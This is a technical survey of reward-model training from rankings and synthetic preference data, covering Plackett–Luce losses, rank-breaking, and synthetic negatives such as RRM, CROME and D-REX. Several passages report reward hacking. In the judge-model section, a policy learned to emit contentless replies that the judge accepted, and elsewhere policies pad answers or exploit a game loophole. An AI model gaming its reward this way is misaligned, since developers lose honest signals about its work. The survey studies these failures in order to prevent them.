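Plackett–Luce makes no allowance for responses that resemble each other. Suppose three responses have equal scores and two of them are near-copies. The model gives each response a one in three chance of first place. But a person who likes the two kinds of answer equally might still choose the third response half the time, since rewording an answer doesn't make it more attractive. No set of scores can match both that choice and an even split between the third response and either copy alone. Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem. If half of a city's travellers drive and half take a red bus, painting some of the buses blue shouldn't make any drivers switch to the bus.

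Near-copies can distort the scores as well as the predictions. Suppose two of three responses are near-copies. Half of the annotators rank the third response first and the copies after it, in random order, while the other half rank the copies first and the third response last. Every response wins half of its comparisons with every other, so rank-breaking correctly scores all three equally. The whole-ranking loss scores the third response 0.25 below the copies. If annotators report only their first choice, Plackett–Luce scores it 0.69 above them. Discarding the structure of the list protects rank-breaking when the model has that structure wrong. This case is probably common, because responses sampled from one language model often make the same points in different words.

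The assumption also affects estimates of how much rankings reduce the labelling needed. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that for small $K$, asking annotators to rank $K$ items reduces the number of questions needed by a factor proportional to $K$. Their proof uses the fact that, under Plackett–Luce, comparisons between non-overlapping pairs on a list are independent. An algorithm could therefore put $K/2$ copies of A and $K/2$ copies of B on one list and count the ranking as $K/2$ separate votes. They warn that the saving "might be an artifact of the PL model", because a real person would be unlikely to rank the copies independently.

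### How many comparisons a ranking is worth

Even if Plackett–Luce holds exactly, a ranking of nine responses contains much less information than 36 independent comparisons. Let one comparison between two equally good responses count as one unit of statistical information about the scores. Picking the best of $m$ equally good responses is then worth $2(1-1/m)$ units. Adding up the rounds of a full ranking gives

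$$2\left(K-1-\tfrac12-\tfrac13-\dots-\tfrac1K\right).$$

A similar calculation for rank-breaking, which allows for the overlap between pairs, gives $3K(K-1)/(2K+2)$.

| Responses ranked | Pairs in the list | Worth with the whole-ranking loss | Worth after rank-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.34 | 10.80 |

A ranking of nine responses is worth about 12 separate comparisons, since many of its 36 pairs follow from the others. Twelve separate pairs would contain 24 responses, so ranking saves a lot of reading. It doesn't reduce the number of judgements, though, because sorting nine items by comparing two at a time can take 19 comparisons even with the most efficient method. Whether ranking saves time overall therefore depends on whether annotators spend most of their time reading or deciding.

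Asking only for the best response on a list is worth much less. By the formula above, a winner never counts for more than two comparisons, however long the list is. In a related result, *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) proves that an algorithm that chooses the lists and sees only the winners can't learn a ranking at a faster rate than it could from pairs.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. They prove that both losses recover the true weights as the number of rankings $n$ grows, with an error that shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. Their guarantee for the whole-ranking loss worsens by a factor of $K^2$ as lists lengthen, while the guarantee for rank-breaking does not. They attribute this difference to a loose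 proof rather than an advantage of rank-breaking. With many rankings, the whole-ranking loss has the smaller variance, as statistical theory predicts for a loss based on the true probability of the data.

They confirmed this in a simulation with three features, lists of four and nine items, and 10 to 500 rankings. The whole-ranking loss gave smaller errors, and its advantage was larger for lists of nine. But the simulated annotators followed Plackett–Luce exactly, so the experiment doesn't test what happens with near-copies. The table above also suggests that when responses are about equally good, the advantage is modest (14% for lists of nine).

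Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, have a stronger guarantee for longer lists. Their algorithm chooses which responses the annotator should rank next, favouring lists whose scores are most uncertain on average. After $T$ rankings of $K$ responses each, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most about

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}},$$

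ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that fades faster. Quadrupling the length of the lists therefore halves this limit, just as quadrupling the number of rankings does. Earlier guarantees had stayed flat or worsened with longer lists. However, $KT$ is simply the number of responses shown to annotators, so the new guarantee promises no saving per response read. There may be one in practice, because Lee and colleagues prove only that no algorithm can do better than about $d/(K\sqrt{T})$, which leaves room for a faster improvement with $K$.

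In Lee and colleagues' analysis, rank-breaking has the same main term as the whole-ranking version and a smaller secondary term. It also did better in their simulation, contrary to Zhu and colleagues' result. Lee and colleagues explain that the whole-ranking version has to approximate an average over possible rankings when it chooses a list, whereas the rank-broken version can calculate the corresponding quantity exactly. The simulation therefore compares two complete algorithms, and its result may be weak evidence about the losses themselves.

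### Why accurate estimates can still give a bad policy

A reward model can converge to the true scores of the responses that annotators rank often and still mislead a policy. For example, three of four responses might appear in thousands of comparisons and the fourth in only one. If the fourth happens to win, its estimated score will be very high, and a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response will pick it. More comparisons among the other three won't correct the mistake.

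Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist. In their example with four possible actions, the policy that picks the action with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. Their guarantee on the estimate still holds because it measures error mainly in the directions that the comparisons cover.

Their remedy is pessimism, which means judging a policy by the low end of the plausible range for its reward. Let $\hat\theta$ be the estimated weights, $\bar\phi_\pi$ the average features of the policy's responses, and $v$ the features of a reference response. The pessimistic policy maximises

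$$\hat\theta^{\top}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)-c\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\big\|.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the compared responses differ along each feature. The penalty is larger where they differ less, so a high score counts for less if few comparisons support it. The constant $c$ sets how cautious the policy is, and $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. In the four-action problem, the loss of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

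This formula needs fixed features, so developers can't apply it directly to a neural network that learns its own. Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model as a rough substitute, since it keeps the policy near the kind of text annotators compared. Longer lists don't remove the need for such a penalty, because a ranking of nine similar samples adds little information about the unusual responses the policy may produce later.

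### Rankings in language model training

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the developers split each ranking into pairs (rank-breaking) to train the reward model. When they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single pass. With nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text eight times. The developers then kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaged their losses. This stopped the overfitting and saved computation, because the model scored each of the nine responses once instead of scoring two responses for each of 36 pairs.

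Researchers at Berkeley used the whole-ranking loss to train the reward model for Starling, a chatbot they released in 2023. The training data came from Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt. Starling showed that the loss works on a large language dataset, but because the dataset and its source of labels were also new, the release doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

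Lee and colleagues also used Nectar, along with a dataset of search results. They took 5,000 prompts from each, represented the responses with fixed features from a small language model, and used an existing reward model to rank them. Across 20,000 rankings, performance improved as the lists grew from two responses to as many as seven. But each list counted as one round whatever its length, so the longest lists gave the algorithm 3.5 times as many responses as the pairs. The experiment supports collecting longer rankings if they cost little more than pairs. It doesn't show which loss to use, because Lee and colleagues report only the rank-broken version on these two datasets.

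None of these projects trained the same language reward model with both losses on the same rankings. The direct comparisons come from experiments with simulated robots, where researchers can also check how well the resulting policy performs.

### Ranked lists for simulated robots

Choi and colleagues built ranked lists from ordinary comparisons. Their method, LiRE, places a short clip of a robot's movement in an existing list by binary search. The annotator compares the clip with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Clips that the annotator considers equal share a rank. By default, each list uses 100 comparisons.

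With 500 comparisons, LiRE's ranked lists cover about 240 clips, while independent pairs cover 1,000. But each LiRE comparison yields about 11 training pairs, because a clip's place in the list also fixes its order relative to clips it was never directly compared with.

A program labelled the clips using the true reward. Choi and colleagues then trained reward models with a pairwise loss and used them to train policies for eight tasks with a robot arm. They tried the usual Bradley–Terry formula and a "linear" version in which the strength of a clip is its reward $r$ instead of $e^{r}$. Averaging their success rates over the eight tasks gives:

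| Formula and training | Independent pairs | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 300 passes over the data | 40.4% | 45.9% |
| Linear, 300 passes | 53.7% | 74.8% |
| Bradley–Terry, 5,000 passes | 56.7% | 74.6% |

The lists helped in every row, but with the usual formula the benefit was small until training ran much longer. In a test on a single task, with 200 comparisons made by one of the researchers, lists raised the success rate with Bradley–Terry from 38.0% to 78.3%. This result agrees with the simulation, but one person's labels are weak evidence about human annotators, especially on only one task.

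Choi and colleagues take these gains as evidence that lists convey strength of preference. A simpler explanation is that the reward model trained on many more correct pairs. When labels contain no errors, every pair inferred from a list is correct. With human labels, one mistake in the binary search can put a clip in the wrong part of the list and reverse several pairs. But LiRE held up better than independent pairs when the researchers flipped up to 30% of the labels, so this risk may be smaller than it seems.

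They also compared the pairwise loss with a listwise one on the same ranked lists. The pairwise loss gave better policies on five of the eight tasks with 500 comparisons, and on six with 1,000. Its average success rate was 74.8% against 67.0% with 500 comparisons, and 82.9% against 70.1% with 1,000. However, nearly all of the difference at 500 comparisons comes from one task, pressing a button from above with a wall in the way, where the pairwise loss reached 79.1% and the listwise loss 17.7%. Both averaged about 74% on the other seven tasks. They also call the pairwise loss more stable, but with 500 comparisons its results varied more between runs than the listwise loss's on six of the eight tasks.

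To save computation, Choi and colleagues used a listwise loss other than the Plackett–Luce likelihood in this test. They gave the ranks evenly spaced target scores and trained the reward model to match the chance that each clip would come first. Even spacing assumes the gaps between ranks are equal, which the rankings don't show. The weaker results may reflect that assumption rather than a flaw in whole-ranking losses.

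### Rankings from a vision-language model

In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) made a cleaner comparison. They trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. At regular intervals, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, ranked three, four or five randomly chosen pictures of the robot's attempts by progress on the task. Some reward models learned from these rankings with the Plackett–Luce loss, some learned from them with rank-breaking, and others learned from single pairs.

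The researchers had two theoretical reasons to expect Plackett–Luce to do better. One was the efficiency result from Zhu and colleagues, and the other was Xu and Kankanhalli's proof that Plackett–Luce is less sensitive than Bradley–Terry to small changes when preferences are almost certain.

Each run had 182 rounds of feedback with four requests per round, or 728 requests in total. The table shows the final policy's success rate, averaged over five runs. For rankings, each cell gives the Plackett–Luce result followed by the rank-breaking result.

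| Feedback | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of 3 | 74%, 83% | 40%, 44% | 22%, 36% |
| Rankings of 4 | 86%, 84% | 48%, 52% | 41%, 45% |
| Rankings of 5 | 81%, 89% | 54%, 47% | 26%, 7% |
| Single pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| True reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Plackett–Luce had the higher average in three of the nine matched comparisons. Only one difference reached the usual threshold for significance. On the button-pressing task with rankings of five, Plackett–Luce scored 26% and rank-breaking 7% ($p=0.045$). This difference was no longer significant after correcting for the nine tests ($p=0.405$), but Katkuri and colleagues present it as a sign that keeping the ranking whole can help. It is due more to an unusually low score for rank-breaking, which had reached 36% and 45% on the same task with shorter lists. With only five runs and standard errors as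 high as 22 points, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

More surprisingly, single pairs averaged 55% over the three tasks, compared with 52% for Plackett–Luce and 54% for rank-breaking, even though each ranking contained three to ten pairs and all methods made the same number of requests. The paper emphasises that in each task at least one list length made Plackett–Luce competitive with the other methods. But that comparison gives Plackett–Luce the best of three list lengths for each task, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which length was best.

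The lack of improvement may be because many of the pictures looked alike. The prompt required a complete ranking even when the differences were subtle, so some of the order was probably guesswork. A small follow-up on the drawer task fits this explanation. With only one ranking of three pictures per round, Plackett–Luce succeeded 27% of the time over three runs when the pictures were random, and 93% when the researchers chose pictures from different stages of the task. Three runs are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the gap is far larger than any average difference between the two losses on that task.

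## The case for synthetic negatives and machine-made tiers

In the drawer task, the reward model learned little from rankings of pictures that looked alike. Ordinary preference data may have the same weakness. Both responses in a pair usually come from capable language models answering the same prompt, so both are fluent and on topic, and the loser is often acceptable. A reward model trained only on such pairs is not trained on responses that answer a different question or contain no answer, and a policy in training can produce both. Developers can generate these failures on purpose and add them as losers. They can also generate responses of several intended qualities and use the intended quality as the label.

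A toy reward model shows what ordinary pairs leave out. Let the score be $r=aq+bt$, where $q$ is how well written a response is, and $t$ is 1 if it is on topic and 0 if it isn't. When both responses are on topic, the gap is

$$r_w-r_l=a(q_w-q_l)+b(1-1)=a(q_w-q_l).$$

The weight $b$ drops out, so no amount of this data teaches the reward model that staying on topic matters. If the loser is off topic, the gap contains $b$, and training raises $b$. Real reward models start out as language models and already have some ability to judge relevance, but it can be weak. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs in which the worse response answers a related but different prompt. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 92%, and four models were within four percentage points of chance.

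### Ranking robot behaviour by noise

Robotics researchers faced this problem earlier, because they often train robots on recordings of people doing a task well. A reward function that gives every situation the same reward fits such recordings perfectly. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) produced the missing failures automatically in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. Their method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy a few demonstrations. The policy then repeats the task, taking a random action at each step with probability $\epsilon$. D-REX assumes that more noise means worse performance, so it can rank the recordings by $\epsilon$ without anyone watching them.

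The reward model $R$ scores each state $s$, and a recording's score is the sum. If recording $\tau_i$ has more noise than $\tau_j$, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on the two sums:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{s\in\tau_j}R(s)-\sum_{s\in\tau_i}R(s)\Big)$$

Features that become rarer as noise increases tend to get a positive reward, and features that become more common get a negative one. Features that are equally common at every noise level don't help predict the ranking. Brown and colleagues also prove that each randomly chosen, correct comparison halves the set of reward functions that remain possible, so seven comparisons rule out 99% of them. Comparisons generated by adding noise aren't randomly chosen, so the 99% figure is only a guide.

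They tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, with 100 recordings for each. Performance fell almost steadily as they added noise. They then used PPO to train policies on the learned rewards, and eight of the nine outperformed the best demonstration. In Breakout, for example, the policy scored 94.7, against 59.0 for the best demonstration. The exception was Pong, where the policy scored −9.5 against 14.0.

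These scores come from the best of three training runs, so they overstate the method's typical performance, and the largest gain came from a known loophole in the game Q*bert. Noisy players also tend to lose sooner, so a reward model could rank many recordings correctly just by rewarding longer play. To test whether this explained some of the results, Brown and colleagues trained a policy that earned one point per time step. D-REX did better than this policy in every game except Pong, so its reward models had learned more than survival.

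D-REX is strong evidence for synthetic negatives in one respect. In reinforcement learning tests, its reward models could guide a policy to outperform the demonstrations, even though the noisy recordings were mostly no better than those demonstrations. The main doubt is whether noise always lowers quality, since *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks.

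Later projects make failures from videos of successful robots. *ReWiND* (2025) plays part of a video backwards, so that a robot picking up a cup appears to drop it. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) keeps the video and changes the instruction, so that a successful attempt at one task becomes a failure at another. It also cuts videos short to show partial progress. The resulting dataset has 54,135 examples, graded on five levels of progress.

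They chose five levels after an experiment on three simulated tasks. Reward models that predicted progress, either on five levels or on a continuous scale, trained policies nearly as well as the true reward did. A reward model that predicted only success or failure trained clearly worse policies. On real robots, their 8-billion-parameter reward model produced better policies than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as good as those trained on human rewards.

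Each method of generating synthetic failures covers only some kinds of failure. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that a real fall, such as a dropped cup, happens forwards in time, unlike the motion in a rewound video. The survey also warns that a reward model may learn to recognise traces of the generation method rather than the failure itself. *Position* (2026) argues that robot reward models need recordings of real bad behaviour.

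### Ranking responses by model size

In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) ranked chatbot responses by how they were produced. Their method, ALMoST, assumes that larger models write better responses than smaller ones, and that responses improve when the prompt includes more or better example conversations.

They sent 10,000 prompts to five combinations of LLaMA model and example conversations, and ranked the five responses to each prompt by these rules. To check the rules, they had GPT-4 compare several combinations with the chatbot Alpaca-7B on 80 questions. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order.

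| Model and examples in the prompt | Place in ALMoST's ranking | Wins out of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters, 3 careful examples | 1 | 77 |
| 13 billion, 3 careful examples | Not used | 59 |
| 7 billion, 3 careful examples | Not used | 52 |
| 30 billion, 5 standard examples | 2 | 39 |
| 13 billion, 3 standard examples | 3 | 17 |
| 7 billion, 3 standard examples | 4 | 12 |
| 7 billion, 1 standard example | 5 | 12 |

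With careful examples, the 7-billion-parameter model won more often than a model four times its size that had more examples. This result contradicts the rule that larger models write better responses but fits the rule that better examples lead to better responses. ALMoST has no principle for choosing between the two rules when they conflict. Kim and colleagues avoided the conflict in their training data by giving careful examples only to the largest model. The five combinations they used were therefore in the right order on average, except that the bottom two were equally good.

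A ranking that holds on average is often wrong for a particular prompt, so the researchers filtered the pairs. One filter removed evasive answers and most pairs in which the supposedly better response was unusually short. Another used a separate reward model, trained on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and removed pairs whose ranking did not match its scores. This left about 13,700 pairs.

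| Training data or rule | Accuracy on human preferences |
|---|---|
| Always choose the longer response | 59.4% |
| ALMoST, without the filter for length and evasion | 55.5% |
| ALMoST, without the Stack Exchange filter | 63.3% |
| Stack Exchange votes alone | 63.7% |
| ALMoST, with both filters | 65.2% |
| Human comparisons, 11,738 | 65.2% |
| Human comparisons, 43,835 | 71.8% |

The filtered data was as good as a similar number of human comparisons from single-turn conversations, although the test also included longer conversations. But without the filter for length and evasion, the reward model did worse than always choosing the longer response. The full method beat the Stack Exchange votes by only 1.5 points. Much of its accuracy therefore depends on what the researchers already knew about good answers and on human votes from elsewhere.

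Kim and colleagues then trained a policy against this reward model with PPO. Human judges preferred the PPO-trained policy in 37.5% of comparisons and the version before PPO in about 26%, with ties in the rest, so the reward model was at least good enough for a short round of reinforcement learning.

Researchers still use the size rule. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) marked every response from a 3-billion-parameter model as better than the response from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They used these pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, which needs no reward model. That model matched Tülu 3, an open model whose developers had used much larger models to write responses and GPT-4o to judge them.

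Geng and colleagues also used DPO to train a model to prefer responses with three bold headings over responses with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 bold headings per response to 81.1. The pairs taught it a direction of change, which is useful if the direction is towards higher quality. But if the procedure for making pairs also leaves some other consistent difference between winners and losers, training may increase that difference just as much.

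### Responses borrowed from other prompts

ALMoST's responses all come from models answering the prompt, so they give a reward model no examples of off-topic failures. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, to argue for adding such failures.

In their graph, an annotator's choice can have two causes. One is $S$, how well each response serves the prompt. The other is an artefact $A$, a feature such as length, formatting or a stock phrase that depends on the responses but not on the prompt. An arrow runs from $S$ to the choice. The reward model should behave as if no arrow ran from $A$ to the choice, but ordinary training may not determine whether one exists.

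Suppose the better response in every training pair is also longer, and the difference in length $A$ is always twice the difference in quality $S$. The three reward models below then give identical predictions on the training data. They disagree when a policy writes a response that is worse but much longer.

| Score gap | Chance of preferring the first response in a training pair ($S=1$, $A=2$) | Chance of preferring a padded, worse response ($S=-1$, $A=4$) |
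|---|---|---|
| $2S$ | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| $A$ | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| $S+A/2$ | 0.88 | 0.73 |

More pairs of the same kind won't help, because all three reward models fit them equally well. Liu and colleagues prove this in general for perfectly correlated $S$ and $A$. The correlation is weaker in real data. About 60% of the preferred responses in their dataset were longer, so many pairs do separate length from quality. But annotators may favour length itself, in which case $A$ does affect the labels and collecting more of them only confirms that effect.

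RRM adds pairs in which the artefact can't predict the label. For each prompt, it borrows both responses from each of two other prompts. The question about the Moon, for example, might get borrowed answers about poached eggs and income tax. RRM labels each of the question's own two responses as better than each of the four borrowed ones, which gives eight new pairs. The four borrowed responses form six more pairs, which RRM labels as ties because neither response answers the question.

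A long, well-formatted answer about eggs therefore wins under its own prompt but loses under the Moon prompt. It loses even to the wrong answer about the Earth's shadow, because RRM assumes the losing response in an ordinary pair is still acceptable.

Ties discourage reward models from learning artefacts more directly. Suppose that when only one response in a pair has bold text, that response wins 80% of the time. A reward model whose only input is the presence of bold text learns a bonus of $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ for it. If the developer adds an equal number of tied pairs that also differ in bold text, each labelled 0.5, the average label drops to 0.65 and the bonus to 0.62. With six ties for every ordinary pair, the bonus is 0.17.

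However, a network that also takes the prompt as input can instead fit this data by giving off-topic responses equally low scores and still rewarding bold text among on-topic ones. Liu and colleagues claim to prove that the added pairs remove the arrow from $A$, but their argument doesn't rule this solution out, because the biased ordinary pairs stay in the training set.

They began with 700,000 ordinary pairs, which yield 9.8 million added ones. They used a reward model trained on the ordinary pairs to score half of the added ones, and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. This brought the training set to 2.4 million pairs, so the reward model had clearly misjudged about a third of the pairs they checked. Many of the misjudged pairs were probably ties.

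Training on the larger set raised accuracy on the first *RewardBench* from 80.6% to 84.2%. Nearly all the improvement came from difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The difficult chat questions include many of the pairs *HARVE* used to test responses to the wrong prompt, so part of this test closely resembles the added data.

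Liu and colleagues also trained policies, and the next table shows their results on AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses with GPT-4's and can adjust the win rate for length. ODIN is an earlier method that corrects the reward only for length.

| Reward model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
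| RRM without ties | 43.2% | 51.7% | 1,722 |
| RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

RRM gained 19 points after the adjustment for length but only two before it. It mainly helped by stopping the policy from padding its answers. ODIN achieved most of that by correcting for length alone, and the ties made almost no difference.

The researchers trained these policies with DPO, not online reinforcement learning. The starting model generated five responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on those pairs, so the policy could not keep searching for new responses that the reward model overrates. Best-of-$n$ sampling optimizes somewhat harder against a reward model. With 64 responses to choose from, RRM raised the adjusted win rate from 40.5% to 62.8%.

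### Edits that change one cause of quality

A reward model can reject borrowed responses just by checking the topic. A harder negative stays on topic and gets one thing wrong. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) chooses the label first, then asks a language model to rewrite a response so that it becomes better or worse in particular respects, such as accuracy or completeness. In one example, a story to be summarized, a family's car breaks down, they call a breakdown service, and a police officer then calls a different tow truck. The worse summary leaves out the family's call. Reward models trained on these pairs beat those trained on other synthetic data on three datasets. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that the rewritten responses differ from those a model would write without such instructions.

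Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine such edits with ties. Their method, CROME, asks a language model which attributes make a good answer to each question. The model then rewrites a weak answer to improve one attribute, or a strong one to damage it. Answer D about the Moon, a copy of the correct answer A with one error inserted, is an example of a damaged version.

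An edit can also change irrelevant features. Adding an explanation to the vague answer B makes it more complete but also longer, so the reward model could learn to reward length. CROME therefore pairs both versions of B with an unrelated question, such as one about poached eggs, and labels them as a tie so that the model learns not to reward the extra length. CROME does the same with ordinary pairs. For ties it uses the soft-label loss with a probability of one half, so a gap of 2 between tied answers gives a gradient of $\sigma(2)-\tfrac12=0.38$, and training narrows the gap until it reaches zero.

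Developers using CROME don't need to list the irrelevant features in advance. Srivastava and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of real causes of quality, and only logarithmically on the number of irrelevant features. With ten causes, going from 100 irrelevant features to 10,000 multiplies the term that depends on them by only 1.4. But the proof assumes that changing a cause never changes an irrelevant feature. The longer version of B violates this assumption, and CROME uses ties partly to handle such cases.

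Srivastava and colleagues trained CROME, RRM and an ordinary reward model on the same preference dataset, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the edits. They tested two designs, one that scores each response and one that takes both responses together and predicts the winner. The table shows accuracy on *RewardBench*.

| Base model | Design | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | Scores | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
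| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Pairs | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Scores | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Pairs | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | Scores | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | Pairs | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |

CROME ranked first every time. Its lead over RRM came from safety and reasoning, where it scored higher in all six comparisons. It scored slightly lower on easy chat in five of them and lower on difficult chat in three.

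Some of this improvement may come from knowledge copied from Gemini. When Srivastava and colleagues used a smaller open model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, to write the edits instead, CROME still beat RRM, but its lead fell by about half, from 5.3 points to 2.6.

On *reWordBench*, the altered version of *RewardBench*, CROME was the most accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of change. (The benchmark's data wasn't public, so the researchers recreated it with advice from its developers.) The changes reduced CROME's accuracy by 19.8% and RRM's by 21.5%, relative to the original benchmark. So CROME was more accurate than RRM on altered text mainly because it was more accurate to begin with, and only slightly because the changes affected it less.

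Ties helped more here than they did in RRM. Every version of CROME with ties did better than a version with only the edits. The researchers also tried making ties by rewriting. In one version, a language model gave the worse answer the content of the better one but kept the worse answer's style. This version did best on *reWordBench*, while ties between answers placed under unrelated questions did best on *RewardBench*. Rewriting tests style more directly, but the label is wrong whenever the rewrite also changes the content.

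In best-of-$n$ sampling, each reward model picked from the same number of responses and GPT-4 compared the picks. Against RRM, CROME's pick won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% with 4 responses, and won 45% and lost 22% with 32. At both sizes, CROME won about two-thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties, so its advantage held up under more optimisation but didn't grow. Srivastava and colleagues see the consistent gains as a sign of robustness to rare irrelevant features, which a larger sample is more likely to contain, but 32 responses is a mild test next to the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues used. CROME's picks were also safer on harmful prompts and more often correct on school mathematics. The study didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning.

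### Negatives with no content

The clearest success for synthetic negatives involves judge models, which read a question, a reference answer and a response, and decide whether the response is correct. The policy gets a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a flaw in these judges that they discovered when a training run collapsed. The policy had learned to write very short responses without a solution, and the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept accepting them. Other well-known models made the same mistake, some of them most of the time.

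The researchers started from an existing set of 160,000 judged responses. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. An opening sentence typically restates the task without solving any of it, so they labelled all of these responses as incorrect. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the combined data and tested it on ten contentless responses that weren't in the training set, across five collections of questions.

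| Judge with 7 billion parameters | Average share wrongly accepted | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Trained on the 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Trained on those and the 20,000 negatives | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

The negatives nearly eliminated the failure, and the judge agreed with people about as well as before. The fair comparison is with the middle row, whose judge had the same starting model and the same ordinary data. Ordinary examples had already removed most of the errors, and the negatives removed nearly all of the rest, including most of the worst case. The worst case matters more than the average in a reward model because a policy needs to find only one response that exploits it.

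This case was favourable because the label was almost certainly right and the failure was easy to describe. Zhao and colleagues also knew about the failure already, because a policy had exploited it. Other developers search for failures by optimising against the reward model.

A small set of negatives may not be enough. In *HARVE*, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini insert specific faults into good answers about law and policy, such as false authority or missing caveats. They then fine-tuned eight reward models on about 160 pairs of good and faulty answers, mixed with ordinary data. Accuracy rose by an average of about 7 points on the faults each model handled worst.

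They got more from the same pairs without fine-tuning. For each type of fault, they averaged the difference in the reward model's internal state between the faulty and the good answers, using only pairs the model had ranked wrongly. They then changed the final layer so that these differences no longer raised the score. This improved accuracy by more than 20 points, so some of the benefit of synthetic negatives may come from using them to locate a reward model's errors rather than as extra training data.

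## Whether synthetic negatives and anchors teach shortcuts

A language model that inserts an error into a good answer usually changes other things too. It may favour certain words or lengthen the sentence it edits. If the edited answer is always the rejected one, a reward model can rank all the synthetic pairs correctly by detecting these changes, without judging the quality of the answers.

### What a trace does to training

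Suppose half the training pairs are ordinary comparisons and the other half set a good answer against an edited one. A reward model that detects only the trace gets every synthetic pair right. On the ordinary pairs, where neither response has the trace, it guesses. Its accuracy is

$$0.5\times1+0.5\times0.5=0.75,$$

which may look acceptable to a developer who checks only the overall figure. If a share $s$ of the pairs is synthetic, the accuracy is $(1+s)/2$, so a dataset that is 90% synthetic gives a reward model with no grasp of quality a score of 95%.

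A real reward model would still learn about quality from the ordinary pairs. But the synthetic ones may add almost nothing. Let the score be $r=aq-ct$, where $q$ is quality and $t$ is 1 if the response has the trace and 0 otherwise. If the good answer is better by $\Delta q$, the gap in a synthetic pair is $a\,\Delta q+c$, and the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss on the quality weight $a$ is

$$-\big(1-\sigma(a\,\Delta q+c)\big)\,\Delta q.$$

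The factor in brackets is 0.5 when the gap is zero, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. It shrinks the same way whether the gap comes from quality or from the trace, so once $c$ is large, the synthetic pairs barely train $a$, even if $a$ is still close to zero.

Inserted errors are often subtle, which makes this worse. If $\Delta q=0.2$, both weights start at zero and training uses only the synthetic pairs, each small step raises $c$ five times as much as $a$. When the gap reaches 5, $c$ is 4.81 and $a$ is 0.96. Without the trace, $a$ would have to reach 25 to produce the same gap.

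The policy's own mistakes don't have the trace left by inserting an error. This reward model scores answer D about the Moon, which contains an inserted error, 5 points below the correct answer A. If the policy makes the same mistake unprompted, it loses 0.19 points.

Anchors can fail in the same way. If one procedure produces all the responses marked "bad", the reward model can learn to give low scores to the traces that procedure leaves in the text. It will then score the anchors correctly, but a bad answer from the policy lacks those traces and may get any score. The anchors therefore don't fix the scale for the policy's responses, which are the ones the developer needs to score.

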